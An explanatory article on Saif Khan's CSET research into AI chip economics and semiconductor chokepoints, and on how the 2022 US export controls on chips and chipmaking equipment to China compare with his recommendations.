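# Saif Khan: research on AI chips, work in the US government and views on chip exports

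## Who is Saif Khan, and what did "AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter" explain?

Saif Khan is an American technology policy specialist who works on AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, and on the rules that decide which countries may buy them. Khan has two physics degrees from Wayne State University, a law degree from Ohio State University, and a decade of experience as an intellectual property lawyer at the firm Brinks Gilson & Lione and at technology companies including Hewlett-Packard, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Georgetown University opened CSET, a policy research centre, in 2019 to study what new technologies mean for security. Khan was a research fellow there, and Khan's chip papers for the centre date from December 2019 to early 2021. Khan later held posts at the White House and the Commerce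 Department, according to the page *Saif Khan* on the website of the Institute for Progress, a think tank where Khan is now a fellow.

In April 2020 CSET published *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann, and a short version by Khan (2020), *Why AI Chips Matter*. The US government was then considering how to control the spread of AI technology. Khan and Mann thought general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for such controls, which left hardware. Withholding the best chips achieves little if a developer can afford to do the same work on worse ones, so in most of the report they try to show that using worse chips would cost too much.

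### Transistors, nodes and Moore's Law

A chip is a piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries electronic circuits. The basic part of a circuit is the transistor, a tiny switch that is either on or off. Factories called fabs print the circuits on round silicon wafers and cut each wafer into chips. Engineers call a generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it in nanometres (nm); a smaller number means denser transistors. Smaller transistors also switch faster and use less energy, so for decades new nodes improved nearly everything about a chip.

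Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the cheapest-to-make chips was doubling every year. He revised the pace to every two years in 1975, according to a history of chip economics on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Khan and Mann write that this pattern, known as Moore's Law, held roughly from the 1960s into the 2010s and made chips millions of times faster and more efficient. By 2020 the doublings were taking longer and costing far more. According to EmbeddedRelated, several chip factories of the late 1990s cost about $1.5 billion each, while the press reported a cost of $19.45 billion for a 3 nm factory planned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms.

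The slowdown made specialised chips more worthwhile to design. A central processing unit (CPU) is a general-purpose chip that can run any program, and manufacturers sell so many CPUs that the design cost per chip is small. While CPUs kept improving at the old pace, a specialised chip had poor prospects because it sold in small numbers and an ordinary CPU might catch up with it within a few years. Once CPUs improved more slowly and demand for AI grew, specialised chips stayed ahead for longer and had more buyers. Khan and Mann used this to explain why AI chips were taking market share from CPUs.

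### Where the speed of an AI chip comes from

The AI systems in question are deep neural networks, which mostly perform enormous numbers of simple calculations that do not depend on one another. Khan and Mann listed four ways chip designers exploit this.

- **Parallel calculation.** A CPU works largely in sequence. An AI chip carries out a great many calculations at the same moment.
- **Lower precision.** Neural networks tolerate rounded numbers, and a circuit that multiplies short numbers needs fewer transistors. Epoch AI, in *Trends in machine learning hardware*, later estimated from limited data that 16-bit numbers on purpose-built circuits run about ten times as fast as traditional 32-bit ones.
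- **Memory.** Fetching data takes time, so designers shorten the trip, in some cases by storing a whole AI algorithm on the chip.
- **Software.** Specialised programming languages translate AI code efficiently into instructions for the chip.

*AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* counts three kinds of chip as AI chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made for computer graphics and can do many kinds of calculations in parallel. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) have a fixed design for a narrow purpose; IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* gives Google's Tensor Processing Unit as an example. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) fall between fixed and general designs because their owners can rewire them after manufacture, but they are less efficient than ASICs at any given job, as MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* explains.

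Developers chose between these chips based on the task. In training, a network learns from a large dataset, such as a collection of images. Inference is the use of the trained network on new data. Khan and Mann wrote in 2020 that developers mostly used GPUs for training and FPGAs for inference, while ASICs served either. That division has become dated, and none of the 24 chips in a recent Epoch AI analysis, *Chip performance per dollar*, are FPGAs.

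Khan estimated that AI chips are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as CPUs for training. Khan and Mann equated a chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU, the top of that range, with 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's Law. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so the comparison implies one doubling every 2.6 years, somewhat slower than the two-year doubling of transistor counts. At that rate, a tenfold gain, the bottom of the range, equals almost nine years of improvement.

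### What an old chip costs

A country cut off from the best fabs could still design specialised chips and make them at an older node. Khan and Mann estimated the cost of doing so with a model of what TSMC charges. The model attracted more attention in the trade press than the rest of the report, and CSET reposted a TechSpot article on it, *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*, which reproduces part of the table. The model concerns a hypothetical 5 nm chip with the same area as Nvidia's P100, a GPU from 2016. 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* says the hypothetical chip measures 610 square millimetres and has 90.7 billion transistors. The real P100, which TSMC made at 16 nm, has 15.3 billion.

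Khan and Mann estimated the price of a wafer from TSMC's spending on fabs, which at 5 nm was $16,746 for each wafer that a fab can process in a year. They took 25.29% of that sum, $4,235, as the capital used up per wafer in 2020. In TSMC's accounts, depreciation averaged 24.93% of revenue, so they divided $4,235 by 0.2493 to get a price of $16,988 per wafer. For older nodes they counted only the investment that TSMC had not yet written off, which is why their estimated prices for those wafers are much lower.

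| Node | Mass production began | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Chips per wafer (wafer price ÷ chip price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

The number of chips per wafer, in the last column, drops from 71 at 5 nm to 12 at 16/12 nm. Wafers have the same area at every node, but Khan and Mann held the number of transistors per chip fixed at 90.7 billion, and these take up about six times the area at 16/12 nm. A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much but holds about six times as many chips, so each chip costs about 40% more at 16/12 nm.

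A 40 percent penalty would not stop a determined government, but electricity adds a larger one, because the owner buys a chip once and pays for its power every hour. Futu News reported in *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* that a 5 nm chip costs $426 in total, including testing, packaging and a share of the design cost. If, for illustration, such a chip draws 300 watts around the clock and power costs nine cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $237 a year. Over the three-year working life that Khan assumed, that comes to $710, more than the price of the chip. Older hardware that needs five times the power for the same work would use about $3,550 of electricity in those three years, so its owner would save money by scrapping it and buying the new chip, even if the old one had been free. A large AI project multiplies that difference by thousands of chips.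 Counting both production and operation, Khan concluded that chips from state-of-the-art fabs were at least ten times as cost-effective as comparable chips made with old technology. Multiplying this by the gain from specialisation gave the headline figure of 100 to 10,000 times.

In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Scotten Jones (2020) disputed the report's wafer prices. Jones called the 25.29% depreciation rate senseless because TSMC writes off equipment over five years and buildings over ten, so even a brand-new fab loses less than 20% a year. Jones also objected that Khan and Mann had applied TSMC's average cost ratios and margins to every node, when new nodes earn lower margins than old ones. Jones thought the resulting prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not wrong by an order of magnitude. Jones sells a competing cost model, but the criticism is specific and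 checked against TSMC's filings. Correcting both errors would strengthen the report's conclusion by making the old chips more expensive and the new ones cheaper.

According to Khan and Mann, the production cost per transistor fell until 7 nm. But Tom's Hardware, in *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, reported a graph by Milind Shah of Google that shows the cost flat or rising since 28 nm. If Shah is right, the only reasons to prefer a new node are power and speed.

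### The policy conclusion and what it assumes

Khan and Mann concluded from these costs that developing and deploying cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art AI chips was "virtually impossible", and that the United States and its allies should protect their lead in making these chips. US firms dominated chip design and design software. US, Taiwanese and South Korean firms ran nearly all the factories advanced enough to make the chips, and US, Dutch and Japanese firms controlled the market for the machines used in those factories. Khan added that only 8.5% of the world's chip factory capacity could make such chips, and that concerted limits on China's access to the technology could keep it from producing them for at least a decade. Other CSET papers discussed what to target with export controls, the legal rules that forbid exporting certain goods without a licence.

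The conclusion depends on several assumptions that the cost figures do not establish. "Impossible" here means too expensive and too slow, and a state that treats AI as a security priority may accept costs that would ruin a company. The conclusion also assumes that the allies will act together. The 10,000-fold figure compares the best AI chip with an old CPU, which no serious competitor would use. Chinese firms were already designing AI chips in 2020, although the chips were inferior and the firms relied on American software, so the gap that matters for controls on fabs is closer to the tenfold gap between nodes.

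Khan also assumed that computing power would remain a main constraint on AI developers, and that assumption has held up well. Khan cited OpenAI's 2017 tax filing, in which computation made up nearly 30% of costs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that by January 2026, chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies with available figures.

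### The 2020 figures against later data

The prices and ratios above describe the chips of 2020 and are not current estimates, but later data can test the reasoning behind them. Epoch AI found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. Its longest comparison begins with the P100, the chip on which the 2020 model was based. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. So the claim that old AI chips cost at least ten times as much for the same performance easily holds for a nine-year-old chip.

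It does not hold for newer chips. In the same data, the GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, and about 3.6 times that of the A100 from 2020. These ratios are rough because they use peak speeds from specification sheets and prices that include Nvidia's margin. But they suggest that a buyer limited to chips three to five years old would pay two to four times as much for the same performance, well short of ten times.

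The H100 comparison also fits poorly with the emphasis on nodes because, according to IFP, both chips use TSMC's 4 nm technology, so the improvement came from design. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes a stronger version of this point. It models moving a chip from 12 nm to 3 nm while changing nothing else. In a workload like a large language model, about 64% of the running time goes to arithmetic, 10% to delays, and 26% to waiting for data from memory. The new node speeds up the arithmetic more than fourteenfold but doesn't improve the memory connection, which limits the overall gain to 2.9 times at best. The article also describes a specialised 12 nm design that outperforms Nvidia's A100 and H100 in the modelling. Nobody has shown that design working at scale, and by the article's own figures, a 5 nm transistor still uses less than half the power of a 12 nm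 one. The article also conflicts less with Khan's view than it first appears to, because Khan defined "state-of-the-art" as anything at 16 nm or below, technology up to five years old, which includes 12 nm chips.

That generous definition fits later practice quite well. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips continue to be used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release.

The electricity argument has changed most. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimated that over three years a 400-megawatt American data centre would cost just under $600 million for power, $5.6 billion for hardware and $4 billion for construction. Khan and Mann priced each chip at its production cost of a few hundred dollars, but AI companies now pay tens of thousands, which makes the power bill small by comparison. An old chip that its owner has already paid for can therefore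 be worth running for longer than the 2020 model implied.

Power still limits how much hardware a site can run. ChinaTalk estimates that 400 megawatts could supply either 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks or 520 of Huawei's more power-hungry CloudMatrix systems, and that the Nvidia site would do nearly twice the computing. But electricity may not be the first limit a company reaches. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, quoted in CNAS (2026), said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply, not power consumption.

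## Where did Khan find chokepoints in chipmaking, and what did Khan recommend?

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI development by cutting off advanced chips needs to know which of the rival's suppliers are irreplaceable. Much of Khan's work at CSET was about this problem. In a short memo of December 2019, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan first looked for chokepoints, steps in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny others access. Khan concluded that the main one was lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the advanced kinds, and Khan thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years.

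### The supply chain and who controls it

In January 2021, Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson published a much fuller map of chipmaking, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Making a chip often takes 70 or more border crossings and more than 1,000 steps, which they grouped into a few stages.

A design firm lays out the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, since nobody can place billions of transistors by hand. The firm often licenses ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core IP, from a company such as Britain's Arm. A fab then builds the chips on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and project a pattern onto it from a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit design. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, polish the surface flat for the next layer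 and check for errors. Finally, workers at an assembly plant separate, test and package the chips.

The table gives market shares for 2019, by where each company has its headquarters.

| Step | Share of the industry's value | Largest holders | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 29.8% | US 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Design software (EDA) | 1.5% | US 96% | under 1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
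| Fab equipment | 14.9% | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16%, Europe 14% | 4% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | US 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |

A chipmaking step's share of the industry's value is a poor guide to the leverage it gives. Design software accounts for only 1.5% of that value, yet nobody can design an advanced chip without it, and only US firms sell the full set of tools. US firms' one-third share of fabrication, by contrast, overstates their strength. Only Intel, TSMC and Samsung had significant capacity at 10 nm or below for logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Intel mostly made its own designs, so Nvidia and AMD had to send theirs to foreign fabs. China's best chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 14 nm but could process only 6,000 wafers a month at that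 node, about 0.2% of the world's logic capacity at 16 nm or below.

Japanese, American and South Korean firms make the advanced photoresists used in chipmaking. Fabs use these up continually, so a ban on selling them to China would hurt sooner than a ban on machines. But Khan warned that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. It processed nearly all of the world's mined rare earths and supplied 80% of US imports of them.

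### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A lithography scanner shines light through a photomask and projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer, chip after chip. Shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. The best machines, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, use 13.5 nm light, and fabs needed them to mass-produce chips at 5 nm. The second-best, argon fluoride immersion scanners, use 193 nm light, and Khan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their limit was the 7 nm node.

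Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners. Each costs more than $100 million and has about 100,000 parts, several times as many as a car. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in ASML to support the research. ASML relies on specialised light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, and Khan wanted the United States and Germany to keep those components out of China too. ASML's only competitor in immersion scanners is Nikon of Japan.

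Fabs have no good substitute for an EUV scanner. Electron-beam machines can draw lines about as fine, but they trace every pattern individually instead of using a mask, which is too slow for anything except making photomasks and small batches of chips. Imprint lithography transfers the pattern from a template and could in theory be fast, but it produces too many defects. The Chinese lithography firm Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) had reportedly developed a 90 nm machine, but Chinese fabs were not using it for mass production. SMEE planned a 28 nm immersion scanner for 2021 or 2022, with less than a third of the output of leading models. Even a fab that obtains an EUV scanner needs a long period of adjustment before its error rate is low enough for mass production.

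China had lost access to EUV by the time Khan wrote most of this, because the Dutch government decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship the machines there. Khan's proposals therefore mattered most for immersion scanners, which ASML and Nikon could still sell to Chinese fabs. In the 2019 memo, Khan estimated that without these and other advanced American and Japanese tools, Chinese fabs would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best, but was less sure how long that would last. Khan thought Chinese engineers mainly lacked practical know-how, and conceded that nobody could say how quickly a concerted effort would supply it.

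### The case for keeping China dependent

In April 2020, Khan and Carrick Flynn set out the full strategy in a Brookings Institution paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They began with how few advanced fabs the world can support. In 2019, 94 chipmakers had or planned the capacity to make chips at 180 nm or below, but only three at 5 nm, and a leading fab cost more than $10 billion. If a subsidised Chinese fab joined the leaders, it would displace capacity in the United States, Taiwan or South Korea. SMIC already received subsidies worth over 40% of its revenue, compared with about 1% to 3% for Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

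SMIC needed foreign machines, however. Equipment makes up as much as 80% of the cost of building a fab. American, Dutch and Japanese companies sold more than 90% of chipmaking equipment, while Chinese companies made about 2%. Khan and Flynn wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to generally deny licenses for exports to China of lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nm or below, and of other equipment whose markets their companies dominate.

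They projected that China's share of world fab capacity would then fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. Counted in transistors instead of wafers, which gives more weight to advanced fabs, its share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. They expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because demand for chips would be the same wherever the fabs were, so the machines that China could not buy would go to new fabs elsewhere.

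The 0.2% figure is less reliable than the others because it depends on the assumption that Chinese fabs could not keep their existing machines running without foreign technicians to service them. Khan and Flynn cited the precedent of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker that halted production after the United States imposed controls on it in 2018 and foreign support staff left. But Fujian Jinhua was still bringing its first machines online, so its halt is weak evidence of what would happen at a fab whose engineers have run their machines for years. The underlying data also count each site's entire output at its most advanced node, even if that node was only planned.

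China would still import advanced chips under this plan. Democracies could then refuse to supply them to particular buyers or for particular uses, such as the Chinese military or mass surveillance, and those buyers would have no domestic fab to supply them instead. Khan and Flynn hoped this would also give democracies more influence over Beijing's conduct on human rights and regional stability.

Flynn had argued two months earlier, in CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, that restricting chips first pushes the target country to build its own fabs. Khan and Flynn agreed that controls on chips might be unwise until the equipment controls had worked.

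### Which machines to withhold and which chips to sell

In January 2021 Khan published detailed recommendations in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. A companion CSET brief, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China: Current Policies and Trends*, reviewed the rules already in force. According to Khan, those rules covered EUV scanners but not immersion scanners or design software. US officials usually granted the licences that the rules did require, so Khan recommended a presumption of denial when the buyer was a Chinese fab.

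Khan also reconsidered which node a ban should start at. A ban that starts at an older node leaves China with worse chips, but it costs equipment makers more sales and gives China a greater incentive to replace them.

| Equipment banned for nodes at or below | Cost of the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm | Chinese equipment market affected (projected for 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
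| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times | $0 |

Khan called the 2020 paper's 45 nm threshold the boldest choice, but thought a threshold of 28 nm or 16 nm would stay effective longer. SMIC already had plenty of capacity at 40 nm. With a 16 nm threshold, foreign suppliers would have lost only about a ninth as much business as with 45 nm, and Chinese firms were not yet making a comprehensive effort to build tools for that range.

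If the Dutch refused to join, the United States and Japan could withhold other tools that they dominated, such as machines that etch one layer of atoms at a time. Khan preferred to restrict lithography and these other tools together. The United States does not make the scanners it wanted others to withhold, so giving up some of its own sales would make the request easier to accept. Khan treated controls on design software for Chinese chip designers as a fallback, because engineers could pirate the software and the controls would hurt American firms.

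Khan was much more permissive about finished chips. Khan recommended that the United States and its allies refuse sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies that work with the military. The uses that concerned Khan included nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and AI-enabled surveillance. Khan proposed that sellers of AI chips first report who bought them and how many, and that governments then cut off anyone they found developing AI unsafely or for military purposes. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of large customers, because a Chinese buyer could otherwise rent the same chips through a shell company.

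Khan recommended that all other civilian sales continue, warning that broad controls on chips "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, many times the $15 billion that Beijing spent on subsidies, so their purchases helped pay for the lead Khan wanted to protect. Khan's approach would be difficult to carry out because officials would have to know who ends up using each chip. In 2022 the Biden administration went further by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to all of China.

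Khan made a shorter version of the argument in written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 17 March 2021, for the hearing *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*. Khan asked senators to tighten multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment, fund the CHIPS for America Act's incentives for new American fabs, and make it easier for foreign scientists to stay. The United States funded 28% of the world's research and development and China 26%, but the United States and six allies together funded more than half. Khan also warned that American technological leads might not last, because China tries to skip ahead with new methods that make existing advantages obsolete.

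### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Khan accepted that China could respond to export controls by trying harder to make its own machines, with more subsidies, recruitment and hacking. But Khan argued that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency with or without controls, and that continued sales would help it by giving Chinese engineers machines to copy and foreign technicians to learn from. Replacing every restricted tool at once would also be far harder than replacing one, and Khan thought Beijing might balk at the expense and keep importing chips.

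This reply has a weakness. Only 8% of the first $12.7 billion that one Chinese state fund spent on chips went to equipment and materials. China therefore did poorly in equipment up to 2020 partly because it had not tried very hard.

CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a companion to the January 2021 reports, looked at what a serious attempt would need. The study named five sources of help:

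- foreign components
- subsidies
- copied or stolen designs
- engineers returning from foreign firms (about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked at equipment makers abroad, and few went home)
- fabs willing to test and improve unfinished machines

CSET recommended controls on components as well as on whole machines, so that Chinese firms could not simply assemble scanners from imported parts.

Controls may have made the last item on that list easier to get. Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs that would put up with their early models, but a fab that can no longer count on American machines has good reason to. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), CSET analysts Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen found that China's share of the market for polishing machines jumped from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after Washington imposed new controls in October 2022. They thought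 closer coordination with Chinese fabs might help one of the makers, Hwatsing, gain more of the market. According to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), domestic suppliers had 21% of the Chinese market across all types of equipment in the second quarter of 2025, and as much as 40% of the equipment in new production lines.

Analysts disagree about how much of this the controls caused. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published both sides. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad unilateral restrictions "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* counters that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency came before any serious controls, and that China made its greatest progress in sectors that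 had none. Neither argument is conclusive, because a ban can make an old ambition more urgent, and the sectors without controls may have been the easier ones. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese machines, but how well Chinese firms could meet it depended heavily on how difficult the machine was to make.

Chinese firms' market shares for different tools support that reading. The market research firm Yole Group estimates that in 2025 they supplied more than 30% of their home market in deposition, in etching and cleaning, and in polishing. Their share was about 12% in ion implantation, photoresist processing and inspection, and below 5% in lithography, where they still focus on machines for packaging. Feldgoise and Dohmen, quoted in CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*, call lithography "the critical chokepoint".

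So Khan's ranking of the chokepoints has held up. In 2021 Khan wrote that China's best prospects lay outside lithography, and the 2019 forecast that China would rely on foreign tools for at least a decade has three years left. The idea that Beijing might hesitate to replace many tools at once has held up less well, since Chinese firms are now gaining ground in several tool categories at the same time.

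### Whether controls work without allies

The other objection is that if only the United States refuses to sell, Chinese fabs will buy from Japan or the Netherlands and American firms will lose the business. Khan agreed, and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended controls only on things China could not make, and only if all the producing countries applied them together. Khan's example was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. When Washington restricted American sales to it in 2019, leading US chip firms had median revenue declines of 4% to 9%, and Huawei began switching to non-US suppliers. Even a policy of reviewing each sale and usually approving it could drive customers away, because they would fear delays.

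Khan recommended a new forum in which the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, all chip producers, would align their rules and licensing decisions. To win over companies, governments would give each one research funding equal to the gross margin on its lost sales (revenue minus the cost of producing the goods), leaving it no worse off than if it had made the sales. As a last resort, the United States could restrict foreign-made chips produced with American equipment. It did this to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC complied, but Khan wanted such powers kept for serious cases because they impose American rules on allies.

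The Netherlands and Japan later adopted controls of their own, but with gaps. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025 that some advanced lithography machines could be sold to any Chinese buyer except certain named companies. ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. According to California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*, the committee also found that non-American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese entities grew by nearly 50% from 2022 to 2024, while the American firms' share of revenue from such customers fell. The committee is not a neutral judge of Khan's ideas, since CSET's *Rewiring the Chip Landscape* lists Khan as one of the committee's senior advisers. But its figures are consistent with the outcome Khan warned about in 2021.

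Nobody has tried the 2020 strategy as Khan and Flynn designed it. Their projections assumed that China would stop receiving immersion scanners and that its existing ones would wear out, but Chinese fabs have built up a larger stock. The prediction that equipment makers would lose little in the long run is untested for the same reason. Five leading suppliers sold China $38 billion of chipmaking products in 2024, according to Caixin Global. China's share of revenue was 15% at ASML and 18% at Tokyo Electron in the figures Khan compiled for the 2021 report, and by 2024 it was 36% and 44%. To follow the strategy now, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to ask their companies to give up far more sales than Khan had in mind.

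## What did Khan do in government, and how far did the 2022 chip controls follow the research?

Khan had joined the Biden administration by 2021, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Khan's first post was director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, where Khan worked on chips, AI and quantum technology. Khan was also a visiting professor at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), and the two roles overlapped, according to the ARLIS page.

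Khan's other posts came after the October 2022 controls. IFP lists Khan as a former senior adviser to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House created in January 2023. By December 2023 Khan was senior adviser for critical and emerging technologies to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Khan later became counselor to the Secretary and was her principal adviser on AI policy.

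### From CSET to the White House

Khan was one of several people who moved from CSET into the administration. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, took a senior technology post split between the NSC and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology, and Ben Buchanan also joined. Chris McGuire came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence. Officials told The Wire China that the group had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and that the plan then grew to cover AI chips.

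Much less is on record about Khan's own part. The Wire China states that Khan "helped design the Biden controls", without saying which parts. Former officials told the magazine that Chhabra was a key architect. The Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026), also based on interviews, credits McGuire and Chhabra with leading the work on chokepoints and on the legal means of using them. Its account of the controls mentions Khan only in an endnote citing Khan's 2020 paper on AI chips. So Khan very probably helped write the policy, but nobody has published enough to attribute a particular clause or threshold to Khan.

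The group also could not decide alone. An NSC strategy paper settled the approach by the summer of 2021 and a first plan was ready late that year, but the rules came out only in October 2022. The Treasury objected most. Its officials doubted that the United States could slow China down, and thought that Chinese reliance on American technology would give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI. They argued that if China lost access to the best chips, it would build its own industry and end up both capable and independent. Raimondo leaned toward the Treasury's view.

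Khan and Flynn had also wanted to keep China dependent, but by denying it chipmaking equipment while most chip sales continued. The NSC adopted the equipment restrictions but rejected the plan's approach to chip sales. On finished chips, Khan's papers were closer to the Treasury's position. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra later explained the NSC's view that China buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier. He challenged the interviewer to name a sector where keeping China dependent on American technology had worked.

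Critics have objected to CSET's role partly because of its funding. The centre opened with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, and critics dislike one donor having so much influence over the advice Washington receives. Their complaint has some basis, given the number of CSET alumni at the NSC. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the national security commission were the two most influential outside institutions on these policies.

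The best reply to the charge that a think tank captured the decision is that the policy had other sources. The first Trump administration had already blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, pressed the Dutch over ASML's best machines, and shown that American rules could apply to chips made abroad. The commission recommended its own chip controls in a 2021 report, although it was not entirely separate from CSET, since Matheny was a member. President Biden sided with the NSC only after hearing the economic departments' objections. This history answers the charge of capture, but not the narrower worry that people who had already published their conclusions then ran the assessment of whether those conclusions were right.

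### What the October 2022 rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rules on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists concerns about China's military modernisation, its nuclear and missile programmes, and surveillance of its citizens. Chhabra later gave a slightly different account, saying that language models were already a big focus for officials in 2022, but that weapons design was the easiest use to explain, even though it needs too few chips for export controls to affect it much.

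According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the rules required a licence to send China any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-exchange threshold was meant to separate data-centre chips from those in games consoles, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results. BIS would refuse licences by default, which made the requirement a ban in practice. The ban also covered chips made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

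Factories came under a separate set of limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) required a licence for goods going to any fab in China that made:

- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below
- storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers

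BIS would refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs by default and judge those for foreign-owned fabs case by case. It also required licences for parts that Chinese firms could use to build their own chipmaking machines.

The last main element required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production at Chinese fabs, even when the goods involved were not American. Earlier rules of this kind had generally applied only if the American knew that the work would help a weapons programme. BIS reasoned that China mixes its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that a supplier often can't know whether it will. The requirement let Washington restrict the work of some of the foreign technicians on whom fabs such as Fujian Jinhua had relied.

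CSIS expected the fab limits to be devastating and thought they might close SMIC's 14 nm line. But in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC had used older lithography machines, called immersion scanners, and built up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. In 2021 Khan and colleagues had put the limit of these machines at 7 nm, so the chip should not have surprised their readers. Another weakness of the rules was that they treated each fab separately. An overhead track carried wafers between an advanced SMIC fab and an older one, so machines bought for the older fab could serve the advanced one.

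### How the A800 passed and the 2023 update caught it

Nvidia's A100 met both of the 2022 chip tests, so Nvidia needed a licence to export it. BIS calculates a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The 2022 limit of 300 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers gives a score of 4,800 (300 × 16). By Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion such operations per second, a score of 4,992. Its link runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit in the other test.

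Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power as the A100 but a slower link of 400 gigabytes a second. The controls covered only chips that met the thresholds for both processing power and link speed, so the slower link alone made the A800 legal to sell. Joining many A800s together was somewhat less efficient, but BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

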